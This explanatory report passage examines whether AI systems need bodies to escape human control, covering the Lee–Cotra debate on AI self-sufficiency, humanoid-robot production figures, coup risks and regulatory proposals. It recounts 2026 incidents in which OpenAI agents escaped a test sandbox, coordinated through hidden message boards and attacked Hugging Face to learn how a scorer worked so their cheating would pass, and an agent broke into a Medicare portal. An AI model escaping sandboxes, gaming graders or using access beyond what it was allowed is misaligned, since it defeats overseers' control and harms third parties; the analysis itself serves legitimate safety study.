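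A third way for an AI system to act without a body is to persuade or pay people. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book compares an AI system on a server to a crime boss who runs his business from prison. The system could pay, blackmail or trick people, or just ask them for help. When OpenAI withdrew its chatbot model GPT-4o, partly to replace it with one that flattered users less, many users demanded GPT-4o back. In another case, text from a language model led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

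These cases show that a model's words can get crowds of people to act, but neither model was trying to. It is also much easier to get people to ask for a product they like or go to a parade than to do something dangerous. The supplement has no example of an AI system that earned money and hired somebody on its own initiative. Another reader of Understanding AI explains that he could earn money from remote jobs without meeting his employer, then pay people to act for him in cities he would never visit, and that an AI system with a bank account might do the same.

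Finally, an AI system can act through an organisation that gives it authority. If a hospital lets a model decide which supplies to order and which nurses work each night, the model can affect patients through the ordinary work of drivers and nurses, without tricking anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a person may approve a decision without being able to judge it. An organisation may also have the authority to shut a system down but no acceptable way to keep essential services going afterwards. The hospital's manager might therefore be afraid to turn the model off, even knowing that it was making bad decisions.

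### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to find and use a weakness in a piece of software. The agents were supposed to work alone, without the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never correctly solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on these tasks found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another.

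In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with it. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control.

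The agents were trying to cheat. They had soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, and says that its version of the scorer never made the check they feared, so the attack gained them nothing.

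Hugging Face was the main victim. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and later gained full administrative control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Activity peaked on 11 July. Wijk and colleagues say it then declined because many agents' runs had ended by the next morning, including those of all the main coordinators, and because the remaining agents had found little about the scorer. The agents then turned to OpenAI's internal networks and continued there until 19 July, when a security alert led staff to investigate and begin stopping the runs. On 20 July the staff connected the activity to Hugging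 Face, and OpenAI later quarantined the model mainly responsible. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that its own AI had been integral to detecting the breach.

OpenAI could have stepped in earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected service, which happened to wipe the message board, but the agents had set up a new one by 8 July.

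OpenAI temporarily lost control of its agents in this attack, even though no robot was involved. It did not predict what they would do, and it failed to direct them, since some carried on despite recognising that the attack was probably unauthorised. It was also late to stop them. But the models ran on OpenAI's computers, so it could still withhold what the agents needed, and it did so once it understood what was happening.

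The conditions were also unusual because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out what they could do. The company's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

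### The breach of the Medicare portal

In the other incident, OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending in Australia. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency in charge of the portal that the agent had read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

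Nobody stopped this breach either. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of past runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September. Agency staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening, 88 days after the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agrees in Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* that the breach might never have come to light without the email. He also calls it "not super-sophisticated". OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted in ways nobody intended.

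Sienicki and Sienicki say that people who are supposed to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop it. In Australia, officials lacked the information for almost three months. They did have a workable way to stop the problem, since they took the portal down within hours of confirming the weakness.

A body makes an AI system easier to control in one respect, because its misbehavior is easier to notice. When the humanoid in Beijing began thrashing on the floor, everyone nearby knew at once. Software can misbehave for weeks without anyone noticing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had been nearly inactive for a decade. OpenAI acknowledged that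 it had not made the episode public.

### Timothy B. Lee's case for the importance of hands

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, thinks software without a body soon runs into limits. He has held roughly this view since at least 2014, when Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* summarised an article he wrote for Vox. He thinks taking over the world requires workers, infrastructure and natural resources, and that an AI system would start with none of them.

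Replying to readers of his newsletter, Lee imagines an AI system with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers. He argues that even this system could not simply build an army. A large factory needs a permit almost anywhere in the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what it was for. Factory workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. On a deserted island, the system would first have to build ports and airports, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops might produce plenty of guns, but Lee thinks a global war would also require heavy equipment that they could not make.

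His argument depends on how many people a plan needs. Suppose each person involved has a 2% chance of working out what is going on and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is:

1 − 0.98ⁿ

This is about 98% with 200 workers and about 10% with five. Lee's argument is therefore persuasive for armies and factories, but much less so for a plan that needs only a few helpers.

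The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on a plan of the second kind. It describes as plausible that a superintelligent system would need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Nobody has shown that this would be enough. The assistants would also be more likely than a factory worker to ask what they were handling, so 2% may be far too low for them. On the other hand, people who don't know what their work is for, such as warehouse packers who see only boxes, can't report it.

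The 2026 incidents partly support Lee. Several hundred agents worked together for days and obtained passwords and data, but no physical power. Hugging Face noticed them, and OpenAI could stop them. But the incidents also show that Lee cannot count on people noticing, though breaking into a statistics portal is far less conspicuous than building an army.

Stopping an AI system might not stop the damage. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that in a fragile enough system, one action by the AI system could set off failures that keep spreading after it has stopped. They don't claim that these failures would lead to extinction, and they say that claim would need a separate argument at every step.

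Lee accepts that AI could affect politics unpredictably, but regards that as a very different claim from predicting human extinction. One of his readers replies that an AI system that pushed countries closer to nuclear war would be bad enough. Much of their disagreement comes from discussing different outcomes. Lee's evidence is about conquest, and an AI system could do serious harm, or escape its developers' control for a while, without conquering anything.

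### Whether loss of control requires a body

People can lose control of an AI system for a time even if it has no body, as OpenAI did in July. Whether they could lose control of one permanently is less certain. An AI system that relied on people for electricity and repairs would remain vulnerable if enough of them refused to provide these. To escape that dependence, it would need physical labour from machines or from people who could not or would not refuse. But it would not need a body of its own at the start, because it could use existing machines and workers.

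Nor is a body sufficient. A robot vacuum cleaner has one, and its owner can pick it up and put it in a cupboard.

Robots could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a plan needs. If they did the work of 190 of the 200 factory workers, the chance that somebody would report the plan would fall from about 98% to 18%. But an AI system that had to buy 190 humanoids would leave a trail of orders and deliveries, and the factory would still need a permit. The danger would be greater if the robots already worked there and took instructions from a server that the system could break into.

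The effect of a body on human control therefore depends on how many robots there are and how they are connected. One robot behind a fence, running its whole model on board, adds very little to what a software agent can already do. A million robots controlled by a single remote model would give that model, or anyone who took it over, a workforce that could not refuse orders. A ban on bodies would prevent that, but it would not have prevented the intrusions into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. The remedy for those was tighter limits on what software could reach and closer monitoring of what it did.

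## How robots could end AI's dependence on human labour

People could eventually stop AI by refusing to make its chips, maintain its data centres or run its power stations, even if nobody could switch it off directly or find every copy. If millions of robots could do those jobs, people would lose this way of stopping it.

Withholding human labour is a clumsy way to control AI even now. If people stopped making new chips, the ones already in data centres would keep working for years. A walkout at power stations would take effect much sooner, but it would also cut off electricity to hospitals and homes.

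### What AI would need to survive without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for forecasters. She uses the term for a set of AI systems, with supporting chips, factories, power supplies and robots, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

A model could have all the necessary skills and still fail this test. If people had chosen not to automate power station repairs, the model might not get enough robots working before the grid failed. Cotra is happy for the definition to depend on what people have actually automated. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of being able to.

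Merely to stay on, the AI systems would have to maintain the power grid and the buildings that house their chips, and replace whatever wore out. To multiply, they could at first make their programs more efficient and fit more copies onto the same chips. After that they would need robots to do the following:

- mine quartz pure enough for semiconductors
- turn the quartz into silicon wafers
- etch circuits into the wafers with lithography machines
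- put up data centres for the new chips
- build power plants to run them
- make and repair the robots that do all this

Each job depends on others that are not on the list. A lithography machine needs lenses, lasers and spare parts, which need their own factories. Over time, the systems would also have to find new sources of materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their industry, and protect the grid from geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks they would eventually go far beyond human science and perhaps run on microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours. This is much more speculative than the prediction that robots could repair a power line.

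She chose this milestone partly because it bears on human extinction. AI systems that killed everyone before the systems could keep themselves running would soon shut down too, so systems that planned ahead and aimed to survive would have a reason to wait. A system that misjudged how much it needed people, or had no goal of surviving, could still kill them.

AI systems would not have to do their own manual work to take over the world. Kings depended on farmers for their food and still ruled them. Needing people's labour does not stop someone from ruling them if they can't collectively refuse to work. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems could hold power securely while people did the key physical jobs for them, and that they could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, a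 research note for people who want to work on AI safety, overstates her view when it cites her as arguing that any lasting takeover requires self-sufficiency.

### The debate between Cotra and Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagree about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January post she said it might happen within five. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

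Lee's doubts come from reporting on machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where robots made by the company Starship, boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour, were delivering lunches. He wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee suspects that the cost of making them reliable and maintaining them left too little profit.

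Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Lee points to their bodies, especially their hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, cited Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers have no sensors that could record what a skilled hand feels, so robots have no such data to learn from. She also gave the common reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes.

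Cotra thinks the robots' brains are probably the bigger problem. One way to test this is to have a person control the robot's body. The press trial of the household robot NEO seems to support Lee, because the robot was slow and unsteady even when a human operated it. But steering a robot through a headset is awkward, and a program that controlled its joints directly might do better.

Some evidence suggests that robots' brains could improve quickly. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for handling objects are trained with about 1% as much computing power as the leading models in other fields. These models lack data, and more robots at work would supply more of it. Robot hands are also improving, if their makers are right. According to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global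 Market Share*, a spin-off of the Chinese company AgiBot has launched a robot hand with touch sensors over its whole surface. Such sensors could provide the recordings that Brooks says are missing, though they don't make a hand dexterous on their own.

Lee thinks AI could become self-sufficient before robots have perfect hands. He says cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs, although people might have to redesign the world's machines with bigger knobs. His objection is therefore mainly about robots' cost and durability.

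### Repair and unwritten knowledge

A human body can work for decades and heals from small injuries like a cut finger. Lee contrasts it with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Nobody will make money from a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

If AI were self-sufficient, robots would have to do the repairs, so breakdowns would take robots away from other work as well as adding to costs. Suppose a robot works for 100 hours between breakdowns. If each repair takes 10 hours of robot labour, including making the parts, repairs use a tenth of the robots' working time. If each repair takes 100 hours, the robots have no time for anything else. Better hands would also help by making repairs faster.

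Lee also wonders whether AI systems would know enough. Much of what workers know is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know things such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong.

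Cotra replies that companies would have trained AI systems on the Taiwanese technicians' work before then, because automating it would be profitable. She adds that the systems might also have become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Collier added that chip factories have a much stronger reason to automate than lunch delivery services do, since AI companies want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee was not sure that replacing the workers would speed up production. He supposed that the factories had already automated most of the routine work and that the remaining workers were there to deal with breakdowns.

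Cotra's first reply works best if automation is gradual, so that machines learn beside the people they replace. It works less well for obscure supplies, such as a chemical that only two factories make, because few companies would train a robot specifically to make them. She expects general-purpose robots to learn such jobs, much as language models learned both to write essays and to answer history questions from the same broad training. So her answer on unwritten knowledge depends on her view that robots' brains will improve quickly.

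AI might also reach self-sufficiency without humanoid robots. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee does not rule this out, but he compares it to building a bird. Airplanes do some things better than birds, yet engineers are nowhere near making a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy efficient as a bird. He thinks developing a new technology that matches the human body could take decades, even with very clever AI.

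### How many people AI would still need

Cotra guesses that AI now depends on the work of tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to find the real number by listing everyone involved in producing and running AI, and then track that number as robots take over the work.

Lee expects robots to do 95% to 99% of a typical job and people to do the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot on a factory floor or unloading a self-driving truck. If AI needs 20 million people today, automating 99% of their work would still leave work for 200,000. Reducing that to 2,000 would require automating 99.99%. Lee points out that Waymo's software could handle 99% of cases ten years ago, and that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

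The number of people needed would probably fall more slowly than the amount of work left for them. If AI needs metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be on site for when the robots get stuck, even if that happens only once a week. Lee therefore rejected Cotra's suggestion that a few thousand people might be enough to help millions of robots. He was unsure whether the number needed was in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

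Depending on only a few human workers would have two opposite effects on human control. If only 2,000 technicians could keep the chip factories running, each of them could greatly disrupt AI by refusing to work. But 2,000 people are also much easier to bribe or threaten than 20 million. Cotra worries most about this stage, when a few willing or coerced helpers could be the only thing an AI system still needed.

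These people would not need much skill. Both of them think AI could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces well before robots could replace them, and Lee thinks the gap could be a decade or more. He hopes nobody would put up with being directed this way. Such workers could still take out their earpieces and stop following the AI's directions, but a robot would have no reason to stop.

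In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra later set out three milestones that help show how human control could weaken gradually. AI production, which includes chip factories and power plants, reaches adequacy when machines could just about keep it going without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would slow it down more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed it up.

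Before adequacy, a strike by everyone involved in AI production would eventually stop it. Between adequacy and parity, AI could just manage without people, but a strike would still do enormous damage, so people would have bargaining power. After supremacy, a strike would help AI production. Cotra expects every country to depend on fully automated armed forces by then, and says AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

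### How far robot production has to grow

Lee thinks the world would need somewhere between 100 million and a billion cheap, repairable humanoids to replace human labour, and that getting there from a first fully capable prototype would take 10 to 20 years. Rachman and colleagues report that about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and that a market research firm projects 82,000 for 2026. That is a 33-fold increase, or about five doublings in two years. To reach 100 million a year, roughly the number of motor vehicles the world makes now, production would have to double about ten more times:

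log₂(100,000,000 ÷ 82,000) ≈ 10.3

| Time per doubling | Time to reach 100 million a year |
|---|---|
| 5 months, as in 2024–2026 | about 4 years |
| 1 year | about 10 years |
| 2 years | about 20 years |

Even if robot production doubled only every two years, it would reach 100 million a year long before Lee's median date for self-sufficient AI. His forecast therefore depends less on how many robots companies can make than on whether the robots can do the work and how long they last. If each robot lasted only a week, making 100 million a year would keep fewer than 2 million in service.

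The figure of 82,000 may be too high. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports that more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year and forecasts more than 50,000 for all of 2026. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives another firm's count of 19,100 for the same six months, with about 60,000 expected for the year. But Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) describes a Chinese industry report claiming that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in those months. The counts may use different definitions of a humanoid. The difference hardly affects long-term projections, because if the true figure for 2026 were half of 82,000, production would need only one more doubling.

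The rate of growth matters much more, and most forecasters expect it to slow. Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports Bank of America's estimates of 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, a doubling about every 13 months. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 for 2030. According to I-Connect007's summary of its report, the research firm Berg Insight expects 26 million a year by 2040, still two doublings short of 100 million.

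Such forecasts have a poor record. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted that 38,000 humanoid robots would ship each year by 2030. The industry passed that number in the first nine months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), a Chinese article on Counterpoint's figures. Berg Insight's forecast was based on 16,000 shipments for all of 2026, but Counterpoint had counted more than that by June.

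### Why shipments do not measure useful work

Most humanoid robots do little that would help AI to survive. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025, but commercial deployments remain limited* (2026) estimates that manufacturers made more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but only about 10% went into real-world use. Most of the rest went to laboratories, shows, or centres that collect training data. The International Federation of Robotics, which represents the industry, counted only about 7,000 sales for industrial and professional use that year. Its secretary general told Reuters that many of those were not doing productive work either, and that carmakers were testing single- or double-digit numbers in their plants.

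According to Counterpoint, 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots. WAM quotes a rival analyst as saying that more than 70% were for industrial and commercial purposes, but a robot that greets visitors at a theme park may count as commercial. IT之家 reports that AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at one group of theme parks by the end of the year, and shipment figures count these the same as 1,000 robots that repair power lines.

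If 10% of the 82,000 robots projected for 2026 went into real jobs and each did half as much as a person, they would do the work of about 4,100 people. Cotra guesses that AI depends on the work of tens of millions. AgiBot, the largest manufacturer, has proposed measuring output instead of counting robots, using units of effective work that it calls "Workens". Such a measure would be more useful than a robot count for tracking AI's independence, provided that someone other than the seller did the measuring.

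Interact Analysis does not expect large-scale commercial use of humanoid robots to take off until after 2032. It projects that annual shipments for real-world jobs will reach just over 700,000 by 2035, and they would have to double about seven more times to reach 100 million. If these forecasts are right, humanoids will not make AI self-sufficient within Cotra's ten-year timeframe.

Non-humanoid robots might do much of the work, though. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, according to IFR (2026), and better AI could make machines like these far more adaptable. Lee still regards humanoids as the best warning sign, because they could take over the awkward last 1% of a job. If other kinds of robot improve quickly while humanoids remain rare, he will conclude that people are still essential. Cotra would count any automation as progress towards self-sufficiency, as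 long as it kept reducing the number of people AI needs.

### Robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion*, by the research organisation Forethought, considers what would happen if robots took over from people in building the factories that make robots. Forethought expects AI to direct human workers first, watching them through phones or other sensors and advising them as they work. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then gradually replace the workers and build more robots, which would build still more. A network of factories could copy itself as a whole, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Forethought thinks very small machines could eventually replace these robots and multiply even faster.

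The first estimate of how fast robots could multiply is based on American factories. In 2022 they produced about 48 cents' worth of goods for every dollar's worth of buildings and equipment. If they had made only buildings and equipment, they could have doubled their stock of both in about two years. Forethought thinks that very capable AI managers and planners could cut this time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

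The other estimate starts from wages. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot with the same abilities could work day and night at twice the average worker's pace, doing six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. Forethought lengthens this to between one and two years because the robots would also need new factories, which are expensive to build quickly. It then halves the result, assuming that AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay makes up half the cost of a robot.

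Forethought presents these as rough estimates, and elsewhere in the same appendix it suggests a few years instead of one. By comparison, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

Growth would also speed up as robots became cheaper to make. From the experience of other industries, Forethought expects robot numbers to double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, this makes a large difference to how long ten doublings take:

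| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Growth never speeds up | 10 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

If the first doubling took two years, all of these times would be twice as long.

Forethought thinks robot numbers might ultimately double in days or weeks, an upper limit on speed it bases on biology. In good conditions, rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. But rats build their bodies from food that other organisms have already assembled, whereas robots would have to make complex parts such as computer chips.

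The estimates for the first doubling are also open to objections. American factories make a lot of food, medicine and fuel, and a plant that makes frozen pizza cannot easily switch to making lathes. The calculation also leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on. If these were worth as much as the factories and had to grow at the same pace, a doubling would take more than four years without help from AI.

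The wage calculation assumes a robot that has a human worker's abilities but costs about as much as today's humanoids, which lack those abilities. It also leaves out wear. With every robot making one new robot a year, their number would double each year if they lasted indefinitely, but if they wore out after a year, the new ones would only replace the old and there would be no explosion. Lee's point about repair therefore matters even more to Forethought's argument than to Cotra's.

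The doubling time would determine how much warning people had. Once robots did 1% of the physical work behind AI, they would do all of it after about seven more doublings if the amount of work stayed the same. Governments would have about seven years to decide whether to allow this if each doubling took a year, but only about seven months if each took a month, which is less time than many laws take to pass.

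Governments would also have strong reasons not to slow the adoption of robots. Forethought argues that cheap robot labour could relieve hunger and disease, and that a country ahead in robotics might gain a decisive military advantage. A country that kept humans running its power stations could fall behind a rival that used robots instead.

### Soldiers and workers who can refuse

People's labour also gives them some power over their rulers. In August 1991 a coup by Communist hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building where opponents of the coup had gathered. Soldiers sometimes obey such orders, as Chinese troops did when they fired on protesters in Beijing in June 1989, but a ruler who gives one can't be sure that they will.

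Someone with an army of obedient robots would not need to rely on human soldiers to follow orders. Recent work on AI-enabled coups, in which a few people use AI systems to do what would once have taken thousands of soldiers and officials, identifies this as a danger. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* makes a similar point about AI systems acting for themselves. The most dangerous physical actions now require several people to agree, but an army that could fight and maintain itself without people would remove that requirement.

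This could happen even if the robots had no goals of their own, never misunderstood an order and never resisted a shutdown. The general who commanded them would have complete control over them, and everyone else would have lost a way to restrain him. Better control over each robot would make this problem worse by making the army more dependable.

Robots as unreliable as today's would be little help in a coup. A ruler who sent out humanoids that broke down every few days would need many mechanics, who could refuse to repair them. Robots' current dependence on human labour therefore protects people from rulers as well as from AI.

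Manufacturers could also build robots that refused unlawful orders, but someone would have to decide what counted as unlawful. A government that controlled the manufacturer could then remove the rule with a software update, which it could not do to an army of human soldiers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a slower loss of influence that requires no coup or hostile AI system. Governments and companies pay attention to people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As machines take over these roles, people gradually lose influence over the institutions that govern them, even though each replacement may look like a sensible saving. Much of this could happen through software in offices, but robots would extend it to physical work and military service.

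Governments already look after many people whose labour they do not need. Pensioners rarely work or fight, but politicians court them because they vote. This suggests that people could give up work and keep their influence, as long as elections can still remove a government. In the last resort, removing a losing government has depended on soldiers and police refusing to act for it. Replacing them with robots would therefore weaken the vote more than replacing every farm worker would.

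The gradual account also depends on machines continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they share the assumption, sometimes unstated, that AI will progress without interruption. If robotics stalled with 99% of physical work automated, as Lee half expects, the people doing the last 1% might have more influence than before. A few hundred repair workers could halt a port or a power station by going on strike, and no machine could replace them.

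The number of people who would share control of the robots also depends on who makes them. Counterpoint found that five companies shipped 86% of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026. If manufacturers could still change the software on robots they had sold, whoever controlled one of those companies could give new orders to a large part of the world's robot workforce without having to persuade any workers or soldiers.

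## Proposals to forbid, limit or license bodies for AI

Governments that want to keep robots under human control could ban AI bodies or let companies build them under certain conditions. Butler wants a ban. Lawmakers have so far preferred conditions, and most seem to have been more concerned about injuries, privacy or foreign rivals than about humans losing control of AI.

### Butler's treaty

In *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, Butler calls for an international treaty to contain AI, which he considers more urgent than any climate accord. The treaty would bar AI from having a robot body or operating aircraft, ships or ground vehicles. It would also bar AI from any access to infrastructure, including electricity grids, water, air traffic systems, satellites, nuclear facilities and weapons.

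Butler softens two of these bans. After writing that AI must not operate ground vehicles, he says civilian self-driving vehicles must come under "new and unique regulation", which could mean permits. He also seems willing to keep the fixed robots in car factories if people fully control them.

The treaty mainly addresses the prospect of AI no longer depending on human labour. It would also prevent robots from falling on people and spare people from having to switch off a robot that pleads with them not to.

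The rules on infrastructure also apply to software. Butler wrote in June 2025, when he believed that people in the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government cost-cutting body, wanted AI to run air traffic control and the electricity grid. Unlike a ban on robots, his treaty would stop a power company from letting a software agent switch its lines. But it would restrain only people who connect AI to a system on purpose, so it would not address cases like that of OpenAI's agent, which got into the Medicare portal without anybody's permission.

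Butler does not say how anyone would check compliance. Humanoids are easier to find than programs, since making them takes factories, motors and many deliveries. But an inspector can't tell by looking at a robot arm whether it runs a fixed program or a neural network, and its owner could switch between them with a software update. If a remote model controls the arm, that model may be in another country. Inspectors would need access to the robot's software and network connections, and companies would resist because this could expose trade secrets. A treaty could avoid the problem by restricting the machines whatever software they ran, but it would then also cover single-purpose industrial robots.

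On a strict reading, the treaty would take Waymo's driverless taxis off the road and end the humanoid trials in car factories. Because Butler doesn't define AI, it might also ban airliner autopilots and any machine learning that power companies use to predict demand. Exempting older kinds of software would reduce the disruption, but it would give companies a reason to describe new products as old ones.

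Butler wants to act now, while robots are still clumsy, because of what happened to privacy. In the early 2000s, he recalls, people warned that technology for connecting the world's information would also expose private information. Hardly anyone listened, and he thinks the damage is irreversible. The comparison is weak for most robots because a company can recall a faulty humanoid, unlike a leaked medical record, as long as people still control the robot. It is stronger for robots that have replaced a whole workforce. If a country's power stations had run without human staff for twenty years, scrapping the robots would cause blackouts until new workers had learned the job. This is a reason to set limits early in the industries that keep AI running, but not to ban robots such as vacuum cleaners.

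### Hossaini's rule on energy

Hossaini would allow AI bodies but restrict how they get their power. He proposes standards against machines that take energy directly from their surroundings. These would be universal, measurable and practical to engineer, like existing electrical safety codes. He prefers such standards to teaching machines morality, because people disagree about what is moral.

A humanoid that someone charges from a socket would comply with the rule, but a solar-powered lawn mower or a robot that burned leaves for fuel would not. An inspector could usually tell from the design whether a robot complies, which makes this rule much easier to enforce than Butler's. Few robots gather their own energy, so the rule would disrupt little, though people who use solar-powered machines on farms or at sea would probably want exemptions.

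Hossaini wants to prevent machines from developing the kind of agency that living things have. A better reason for the rule, which doesn't depend on his theory, is that a robot that cannot gather energy will stop when people stop supplying it. However, the rule would still allow a robot to plug itself into any socket in a city, and such a robot would be nearly as hard to cut off from power as one with solar panels. The rule also doesn't cover machines that make their own replacements, which would be more dangerous.

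He also proposes energy audits of computer networks, because he thinks self-interested programs might already exist there undetected. A project modelled on the search for radio signals from aliens would look for unusual patterns in the world's flows of energy and information. If it found such a program, people could contain it with methods adapted from epidemiology, such as isolating the affected computers and tracing which others they had contacted.

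The audits would have to be very detailed. Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatts and its electricity meter is accurate to within 0.2%. The meter could be wrong by 200 kilowatts, enough to run 20 servers that use 10 kilowatts each. A rogue program on one server would go unnoticed unless the operator measured each server separately.

Even monitoring electricity use might not have exposed the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They ran on computers where OpenAI expected them to be running, so their electricity use probably looked normal. Their messages to one another looked unusual because they were supposed to be working alone. Looking for unusual flows of information therefore seems more promising than looking for unusual electricity use.

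### Testing and certification

Perlo and colleagues want national authorities to make embodied AI systems pass safety tests before the public can use them. Manufacturers would publish a "model card" for each system, describing its training, its safety test results and where it was designed to work. The law could then confine the system to those places and require it to broadcast its identity, as drones in the United States already must. A children's toy would face easier tests than a driverless limousine. Auditors would check the manufacturers, and either a national laboratory or private companies would do the testing. Under a stricter version, companies could use only systems proved safe in quantitative terms.

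Setting limits in advance mainly addresses decisions that machines make too fast for people to check. For example, a regulator can allow a care robot to work in corridors but not on stairs, even though a nurse can't approve each step it takes.

Perlo and colleagues point out that testers cannot try every situation a robot might meet outside a laboratory, so evidence of safety increasingly has to be statistical. Such evidence takes a long time to collect. If robots work for n hours without a serious accident, testers can be 95% confident that the true accident rate is below about:

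3/n per hour

To show that a robot has fewer than one serious accident in 100,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 300,000 hours of operation without one. It could get them by running 100 robots day and night for 125 days. A large company could afford to do this once, but a software update may change how the robot behaves, and the old results would then prove much less. Regulators would have to choose between delaying updates, including those that fix dangerous faults, and approving them on weaker evidence.

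Perlo and colleagues also want robots to carry a "black box" that records what their sensors detected and, if possible, how they reasoned in the minutes before an accident. They accept that this would give hackers another target. In a home, the recordings might show the owner's family.

Some proposals would have the law name whoever is responsible for a robot before anything goes wrong. In *Societal Impacts of Embodied AI*, published in Communications of the ACM, the roboticist Shaoshan Liu observes that liability is hard to assign under existing law when these systems cause harm. One model is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, takes on the driver's legal liability when a car is driving itself. A company that has to pay for accidents has a reason to make sure it can stop and correct its robots.

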